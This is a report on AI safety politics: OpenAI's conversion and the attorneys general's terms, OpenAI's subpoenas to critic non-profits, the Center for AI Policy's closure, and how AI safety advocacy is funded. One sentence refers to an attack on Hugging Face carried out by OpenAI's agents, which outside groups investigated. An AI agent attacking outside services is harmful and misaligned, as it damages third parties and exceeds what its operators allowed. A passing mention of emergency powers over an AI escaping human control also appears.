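OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and several directors left.

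In December 2024 OpenAI set out a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, while the non-profit would own shares in the company and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

A state attorney general supervises charitable assets on the public's behalf. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that extends this power to out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A public benefit corporation has no such supervisor,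 and only its shareholders can sue it for neglecting its purpose. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion said that no public benefit corporation had ever been held accountable for such neglect.

Donors also have little power, because US courts rarely let them reclaim or redirect a gift. According to Fortune (2024), this was a problem for Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $44.6 million and was suing it. The non-profits therefore took their case to the attorneys general, Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware.

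### Two different demands

Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been writing letters about OpenAI's charitable status since January 2024. It wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the non-profit or, failing that, to make OpenAI pay for the charity's assets and give the money to new, independent charities.

A coalition of Californian foundations, unions and community groups, later named EyesOnOpenAI, wanted something similar. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led it. On 29 January 2025 it first asked Bonta to act, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). On 9 April it filed a formal petition, which obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

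In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, value OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer them to a charity with a "genuinely independent" board. It followed a model from the 1990s, when non-profit health providers became for-profit companies and Californian regulators made them fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. The coalition put OpenAI's charitable assets at more than $300 billion, roughly the valuation of the whole company, so it was in effect claiming that the charity owned all of OpenAI.

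A second group of critics, who cared more about control than money, sent both attorneys general the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) on 17 April. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and two staff members of Encode, which was also sponsoring SB 53 in California. They argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control of a leading AI developer. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

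OpenAI's main argument for restructuring was that its competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. The signatories replied that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well, whoever built it, so a competitive advantage served that purpose only if OpenAI was a better developer of AGI than its rivals. They said the main reason to think it was better was its duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

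The two demands were hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had bought out the charity at full value, the coalition would have had most of what it wanted, but the charity would have given up the control that the letter's signatories wanted it to keep. If the charity kept control, its money would stay with a board closely connected to the company.

### The change of plan

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Neither group of critics thought the new plan was enough. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, still wanted the assets in a separate public trust, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. The coalition met Bonta that month and followed up with a letter, Nonprofit Quarterly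 reports.

Some signatories of the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) wrote a follow-up in May. They pointed out that a shareholder's power to elect directors does not change those directors' duties. If the company's board put profit ahead of the mission and the non-profit dismissed it, the new directors would have the same legal duty to balance profit against purpose, and might make the same choice. The signatories therefore wanted the company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first. They also wanted the non-profit to have the power to dismiss the company's directors and executives, or some equally strong means of enforcement.

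The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, contributed research. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. The report gave critics material to use while the attorneys general were still negotiating, but it appeared in June 2025, too late to have caused the change of plan.

### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not oppose the revised restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. It also holds "Class N" shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The table compares the terms with the six safeguards that the open letter defended and the coalition's two main demands.

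| Demand | Who wanted it | Terms of October 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Open letter | Only in decisions about safety and security | In part |
| A duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | Open letter | The foundation's directors owe it in full; the company's do not | In part |
| A cap on investors' profits | Open letter | None | No |
| A majority of independent directors | Open letter | Required on the company's board | Yes |
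| AGI belongs to the non-profit | Open letter | Not included, but the foundation may use the company's models and research | No |
| OpenAI stops competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and helps it | Open letter | The company adopts the OpenAI Charter, which contains this promise | In part |
| A full valuation of the charity's assets | Coalition | Delaware hired a financial adviser, but its announcement gives no valuation | In part |
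| Transfer of the assets to an independent charity | Coalition | None | No |

The safety terms are fairly strong. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up control or move either headquarters out of the state. The state cannot veto these changes under the terms, although Bonta kept his ordinary power to go to court.

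The foundation's independence is much weaker. Experts told CalMatters, in a story San Jose Inside ran as *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, that the company could end up in charge in several ways. The two boards largely overlap. The agreement required only that two foundation directors not also serve the company, and it gave the foundation a year to comply. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

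Whether the non-profit got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The petitioners had calculated that under the old arrangement it would receive nothing for years and then at most 2% of profits for the foreseeable future. A 26% stake is better than that if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company. If OpenAI builds AGI and earns the enormous sums its founders spoke of, most of the money will go to other shareholders, whereas under the old profit caps most of it would have gone to the non-profit.

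As with SB 53, the groups' measured success depends on the starting point used. If a partly met demand counts as ½, the outcome scores 2½ out of 6 on the letter's six safeguards. OpenAI's first plan guaranteed none of them, so the Schneider and Baltz measure gives a gain of |6 − 0| − |6 − 2½| = 2½. But all six existed before OpenAI proposed any change, so the signatories lost 3½ relative to that earlier position.

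### Who changed OpenAI's mind

Jennings and Bonta had the most power over the outcome. OpenAI's investors had made some of their money conditional on a simpler structure, so a long court case against two states could have been very expensive. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general, and does not mention the non-profits.

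EyesOnOpenAI probably did not start California's investigation, though it calls itself one of the driving forces behind it. The coalition made its first formal request in January 2025, when both state inquiries were already under way. In a statement carried by TipRanks in October 2025, Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, or since about spring 2024. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of OpenAI's plans. Only Public Citizen was early enough to have prompted either inquiry.

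There is better evidence that the groups affected what happened next. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had decided to keep the non-profit in control after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general. The October terms also resemble the requests in the follow-up letter, whose signatories had asked for a duty to the mission in the company's certificate and for a power to dismiss directors, which the press then described as undecided. The final terms include the power to dismiss directors, and they include the duty to the mission on safety and security matters. But the attorneys general's lawyers might well have thought of both without help, since they are obvious remedies under Delaware law.

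Musk's lawsuit probably mattered less. In February 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it a "stretch" for him to claim irreparable harm if the conversion went ahead, the Associated Press (2025) reported. No court ordered OpenAI to change its plan. But the suit kept OpenAI's charitable duties in the news and created uncertainty for investors. It also allowed OpenAI to subpoena documents from its critics.

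### The subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can issue one to a person or organisation outside the case without first asking the judge. The recipient can object that the demand is irrelevant or too burdensome, and the judge then decides.

OpenAI subpoenaed seven non-profits, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). In early August 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to him, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered them while Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. On 19 August, a man came to Johnston's home with papers for The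 Midas Project.

OpenAI demanded much more than information about Musk. Calvin said the company wanted all his private communications about SB 53, which the California legislature was then considering. According to The Decoder, OpenAI asked The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston said OpenAI also wanted to know which of its former employees his group had spoken to and what the group had told them.

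Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as a routine part of the case. He regarded a brief that Encode had filed in the lawsuit as siding with Musk, and he wanted to know whether the group had ties to a competitor. He said it was normal for a deputy to deliver a subpoena, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. One of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, told The Decoder that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

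Calvin answered in a post, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, that Musk had no involvement with Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. The documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI requested from him did not exist, according to a San Francisco Standard report cited by Gizmodo. Johnston said The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

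OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk had offered to buy the company for $97.4 billion, and OpenAI says there is evidence that he coordinated against it with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Most non-profits can keep their donors secret, so OpenAI could not look up who paid for the campaign. A defendant is entitled to find out whether its opponent is secretly funding apparently independent groups, if that bears on the case.

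That justifies questions about money and contacts with Musk, but it is a poor reason to ask for every message about a state bill, or for what a watchdog said to former employees. OpenAI could have limited those requests to messages that involved Musk or his companies. The wider requests would have shown OpenAI how its critics lobbied and which former employees had been in touch with them.

In August 2025 a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking further evidence about Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. That ruling concerned the main parties, and no judge seems to have ruled on any subpoena to the non-profits or on their complaint that the demands were excessive.

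A large company can give a subpoena to its legal department, but The Midas Project's only researcher also had to find a lawyer, search the files and decide what to withhold. Former employees of a company may stop talking to a group if they think the company could read their messages, even if a judge later protects those messages. Johnston also reported that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the subpoena. He thought that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as frightening it.

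The subpoenas also embarrassed OpenAI. Calvin published his account after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, having kept quiet until then to avoid distracting from the bill. Some OpenAI employees then criticised the company. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. Encode and EyesOnOpenAI both carried on campaigning, but the subpoenas may have discouraged smaller groups from starting.

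### The lawsuit and the foundation in 2026

Musk's case reached trial in the spring of 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said in January that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his charitable-trust claims too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, under the instructions on the verdict form, this finding ended their deliberations, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it two days later.

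Musk's remaining claims are mainly about competition, such as the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft unfairly shut out his company xAI. OpenAI has brought counterclaims against him. The judge appointed a mediator in July, and Musk had not filed an appeal by mid-August. So no court has yet decided the non-profits' main question, whether a charity may give up so much to investors.

On 6 May, before the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) used new evidence from the trial to ask Bonta to reopen his agreement. It cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that, in its view, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also wanted an independent valuation of the foundation's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee that the group later asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras,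 which it considered evidence of "self-dealing" by senior leaders.

A share sale would make the Class N shares more important. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. Public investors would then own a company whose directors they could not choose. The commentary also says no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity had received fair value. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's own statement that the terms were financially fair.

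In response to a public records request made for the commentary, Bonta's office confirmed that it was still investigating OpenAI. The office can build on the 2025 agreement, which requires OpenAI's senior staff to be available to meet with it every quarter and the foundation to pay the reasonable costs of experts who review any major change.

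## Who pays: the closure of the Center for AI Policy and the main funders

OpenAI used its subpoenas partly to find out who was paying its critics. Donors may influence what any advocacy group says, and can close it by withdrawing their money. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an AI safety group that lobbied the US Congress, ran out of money in 2025, just before donations to AI safety grew to several times their earlier level.

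### Two years in Washington

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. It was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit. By January 2025 it had ten employees under Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer. It cost about $1.6 million a year to run, mostly for salaries and health insurance. It had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress.

CAIP's main proposal was a model bill, first published in April 2024. It published a revised version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April that year, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe*. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would need a private audit before release. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill would also make large data centres identify their customers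 and give the government emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping human control. Illinois's audits, which check companies against their own standards, are much weaker.

Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause in AI development. He said congressional staff responded to the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but were willing to discuss mandatory audits. ControlAI has had more success with blunt demands in Britain, although it started with a statement that did not mention a ban.

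CAIP counted 406 meetings with congressional offices. It said three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, including an edit to give a safety office more power, but it would not name the three because that would break Washington custom. None of those bills passed, and CAIP found no powerful sponsor for its own legislation.

Some of CAIP's other claims are easier to check. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to develop ways for laboratories to check who is ordering synthetic DNA. It also endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, who later wrote to the heads of AI companies in language similar to CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. But Kean had already promised to promote AI safety, so CAIP may only have endorsed someone who already agreed with it. A former employee conceded that nobody really knew whether CAIP's work had made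 a difference.

### Why the donors left

In 2024, several donors gave the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, the group's fundraising appeal from late 2024, describes its supporters as mid-level and major donors worried about AI, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

CAIP's funding then fell by more than half. At least eight funders turned it down or did not answer, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had once supported the founder of AIGS. According to Green-Lowe, none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some said they had better uses for the money or no longer believed in politics as a way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor choice.

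In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month. It sought $400,000 through a crowdfunding page, *Support CAIP's 3 month project on reducing chem bio AI risk*, but did not raise enough to keep going. It stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff. It said it would need $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to start again.

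The former employee blamed CAIP as well as its funders, saying the group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early after disagreements over its direction. People familiar with the funders said these failings explained the refusals to fund CAIP better than any general opposition to advocacy. Some funders also worried that a clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan issue or make legislators tired of the subject.

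The funders' silence made it harder for CAIP to find other donors. A small donor who sees that every large funder has refused may reasonably suspect that they have a reason they don't want to state publicly. Keeping criticism private spares an applicant embarrassment, but Green-Lowe had not heard the funders' objections, so he could not answer them.

CAIP's legal form also limited who could fund it. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and charitable accounts cannot make them. Green-Lowe thought charitable money could have funded about 40% of CAIP's work. He was setting up a companion 501(c)(3) to receive it, but the IRS had not yet approved the new organization when CAIP ran out of money.

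Other advocacy groups did find donors. The AI Policy Institute, a 501(c)(3) that does polling, research and education, has a basic budget of $3.87 million for 2026, more than twice what CAIP spent. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported both CAIP's closure and the launch of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group. It therefore seems likely that CAIP closed mainly because of its own reputation, and that its tax status made the problem harder to solve.

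### Is advocacy underfunded?

Green-Lowe concluded from his experience that donors worried about AI spend far too much on research. In 2025 he searched websites and LinkedIn profiles for people working on US AI governance. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more efficient, but five surveyors cannot help a single builder put up many more houses. He argued that so few people talk to legislators that most new research never reaches anyone who could act on it.

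The count is fairly robust. Green-Lowe left out CAIP's ten employees, who would lower the ratio to 3.1 if all counted as advocates, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research organisation, who would raise it to 4.0. But many think-tank researchers also brief officials and could be counted either way, and outsiders cannot check how he classified people because he did not publish his list.

Estimates of funding are much less certain. The former CAIP employee guessed that about $20 million of the $800 million donors spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, went to direct advocacy. The plausible range was wide, from 1% to 15%, because many donors do not publish their political grants.

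Donors can't tell from either figure where the next dollar would do the most good. Many advocates can use the same piece of research, unlike the surveyor's plan in Green-Lowe's comparison, which is useful on only one site. The sponsors of SB 53, for example, based their case on a report that Governor Newsom's experts had written for general use. Advocates also have to work out what to ask for, whereas the builders in the comparison already know what to build.

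*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French Center for AI Safety, answers that last point. It argues that good measures already exist but companies and governments fail to apply them. One of its examples is DNA screening, which experts have recommended for years and the Trump administration included in its AI plan, but which is still not compulsory. The essay also cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

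These examples make a good case that research alone is not enough, though the essay's author runs a group that would benefit if donors agreed. They do not show that more meetings would work. The essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, changed attitudes only slightly. It concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. That supports having more advocates, but it also means a donor may have to pay for years of meetings before seeing any result.

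The 2026 elections brought more money into AI safety advocacy but did not clearly change the balance between advocacy and other AI safety work. Public First Action's claimed $80 million was four times the 2025 estimate for all direct advocacy, but only 8% of what Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, expected to commit in 2026 to technical research, security and building up the field.

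### The main sources of money

The table gives the latest sums for five sources. Coefficient Giving's figures come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The last row is Nan Ransohoff's estimate, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

| Source | Origin of the money | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
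| Lightcone Commons, a new platform linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method | Several donors | About $20 million expected in its first round |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | A 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | About $665 million at the time |
| Humanity AI | Ten US foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network | $500 million over five years |
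| Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation | Shares in the two companies | $37–100 billion a year for all causes, once both are public |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. In 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety. Coefficient also funds global health and other causes, and *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that its total giving for 2025 was over $1 billion.

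Little of this money goes to lobbyists. By mid-2025 Coefficient had published only one grant to a group that mainly lobbied on AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that gets most of its funding from Coefficient, the funder now has more money than its staff can assess. A new grantmaker there could expect to give away more than $30 million in the first year, so a few people can decide which groups exist.

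The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the donors decide which evaluators to follow. A group that most evaluators dislike can still get a grant if one of them rates it highly and a donor agrees. Zvi (2025), a blogger who has been an evaluator several times, warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that nobody has time to investigate every promising application seriously. Lightcone Commons opened the same method to other donors in July 2026. Zvi (2026) presents it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as a way to prepare for people who will soon sell AI shares and have never given away a fortune.

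Buterin's gift made FLI unusually secure. He gave it in Shiba Inu, a volatile cryptocurrency, so FLI could expect to sell it for less than its value on paper. But he could not take it back, and FLI has been able to run campaigns that would alarm a cautious donor. FLI has also funded other groups, including Encode.

Rights groups rely more on general-purpose foundations. The Humanity AI coalition's $500 million would average $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. The coalition has to divide that among democracy, education, culture, labour and security, although its members also make their own grants.

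Small donors give a group more freedom, but groups rarely have enough of them. CAIP accepted online gifts of up to $10,000 and would have needed 160 of that size a year to cover its budget. AIGS survives on individual gifts partly because it has only one full-time employee.

The largest future source of funding is probably AI company shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that the company had gone public by late November 2026. Ransohoff's estimate covers all charitable causes. If 1% of its lowest figure went to AI safety, that would be $370 million a year.

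### Dependence on one funder

Outsiders can rarely calculate how much of a US group's income comes from its largest donor, because the public version of a tax return usually leaves out donors' names. Many charities must add up how much each large donor gave beyond 2% of the charity's support over five years, and report the total. This is a useful clue, but a total equal to 58% of support could mean one donor who gave 60% or six who gave nearly 12% each.

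Where funding shares are public, a single funder's share can be large. Anthropic's $20 million was a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised by June 2026. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz supplied half of what the super PAC Leading the Future received in 2025. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of all AI safety funding through 2024.

A group that loses a donor of this size has to replace the money quickly or lay off staff. Other funders may share the first one's doubts, since they talk to each other and to the same advisers. CAIP approached at least eight funders, but their refusals were probably not independent.

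Concentrated funding also complicates work meant to be independent. Redwood Research, one of the outside organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is a non-profit that Coefficient helped to start and still funds (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

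The couple moved their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. They will not profit personally if Anthropic does well, but their charities will have more to give. They own no part of OpenAI. In October 2026 Coefficient promised future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

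Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a stock-market crash would hurt many AI safety groups at once. One commenter on Chen's questions reported getting an estimate from the chatbot Claude of a 10% chance that leading AI companies would lose 80% of their value within two years, and said their own guess would, if anything, have been higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after such a crash.

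A successful campaign could have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a group won rules strict enough to reduce AI companies' profits, its donors might have less to give. That gives groups a reason to prefer mild rules, although nobody has shown that any group has weakened its demands because of it.

### Do funders steer policy?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Horizon fellows worked in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks while Congress was considering how to regulate AI. Critics told Politico that this network directed attention to remote catastrophes instead of present harms, and that licensing rules would protect leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that they were steering policy for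 anyone's benefit.

The fellowships met a need for expertise, and fellows work for the legislator, not the donor. But the donor affects which kind of expert is available for free. An office that could not afford a specialist in AI and employment law might accept one in catastrophic risk because a donor was paying.

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people with shared beliefs about a problem and how to study it. They argue that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce these beliefs, which members then take into companies, universities and government.

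80,000 Hours is a good example of what they describe. It recommends careers in AI safety, gets most of its money from Coefficient, and says that most organisations on its job board also depend largely on grants. It discloses all this. But other fields also have their own funders, training and prizes, so having such a network does not make a field's beliefs false. Some people also reached similar conclusions without this funding. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had a long and successful career before he left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI.

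David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). He also accused it of hiring Democratic staff to lobby for the Biden administration's AI policy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to harm start-ups and pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares smaller companies. This is a strong reply to the usual capture argument, that large firms seek rules only they can afford. Anthropic could still benefit in other ways. SB 53 largely formalised Anthropic's existing practices, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor with weaker ones. Amodei has also backed a ban on selling powerful Nvidia chips to China, which would hold back Chinese rivals. He may sincerely believe in these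 policies and also expect them to help his company.

Funders sometimes change what groups do. 80,000 Hours describes how Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered one, and his advice and grant led it to go ahead. 80,000 Hours also warns grantmakers that applicants may treat a passing remark as a condition of funding. A donor could therefore influence a group without intending to.

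Donors also have their own preferences, and Good Ventures has stopped funding some subjects that Coefficient used to work on. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread started by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a reader asked whether Good Ventures also avoided right-of-centre policy work in the United States. The reader had no proof, but if the suspicion was right, AI safety groups that could speak to Republicans would have been short of money just as Republicans took control of Washington.

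### Telling shared belief from bought opinion

Donors usually give to people who already agree with them, so agreement between a group and its funder is weaker evidence of influence than timing. If a group's leaders held their views before the money arrived, as the founder of AIGS apparently did, the money probably did not create those views. The donor is a more likely cause when a group changes its position soon after gaining or losing that donor and nothing else explains the change.

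Tallinn invested in Anthropic, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported groups whose demands would cost him money. CAIP wanted the government to have the power to block new models, and PauseAI wants to stop their development. This is good evidence that his investments do not decide everything he funds. Support for voluntary or mild rules that a donor's company already follows would be much weaker evidence of independence.

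Donors can affect the debate even if nobody changes their mind for money, because they influence which advocates can afford to work full time. Suppose ten groups that want strict licensing and ten that want voluntary standards apply for grants, and a donor funds one of the first ten and nine of the second. Legislators will then hear mostly about voluntary standards, although every group is sincere. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare successful applications with rejected ones of similar quality. Funders rarely publish rejections, and Muehlhauser has stressed that people should not infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal alone.

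### Safeguards

Disclosing donors is the easiest safeguard to adopt. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report from a Montreal non-profit by Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), names Google's charitable arm as its funder and says the authors have no conflicts of interest. The report recommends making AI rules more compatible between countries, which would save money for a multinational such as Google. Readers who know who funded the report can examine that recommendation more critically, but they cannot tell whether the authors would have written something different for another funder.

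Some groups go further and refuse money from AI companies. This rule is clear, but it does not cover people who became rich from those companies. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who are speeding up AI development while paying for work on its effects. A group could refuse their money as well, but it would lose donors such as Tallinn, who helped fund CAIP when most large funders would not.

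Groups can also put research and lobbying in separate organisations, as US tax law encourages. But Mark Beall, who is on the AI Policy Institute's team, has also led lobbying for the AI Policy Network. Legal separation keeps charitable money out of lobbying, but it does not make research independent if the same people direct both. A right to publish findings that the lobbyists dislike would protect researchers better.

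An independent board can refuse a gift or its conditions, but grantmakers sometimes help choose that board. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that he had done a "decent amount of targeted headhunting, especially for board roles". An experienced director may improve a young organisation, but one whom the main funder recommended may be less willing to stand up to that funder. The organisation also needs enough savings for its board to say no. CAIP had about a month's money left in May 2025, so its directors could hardly have rejected a large donor's terms.
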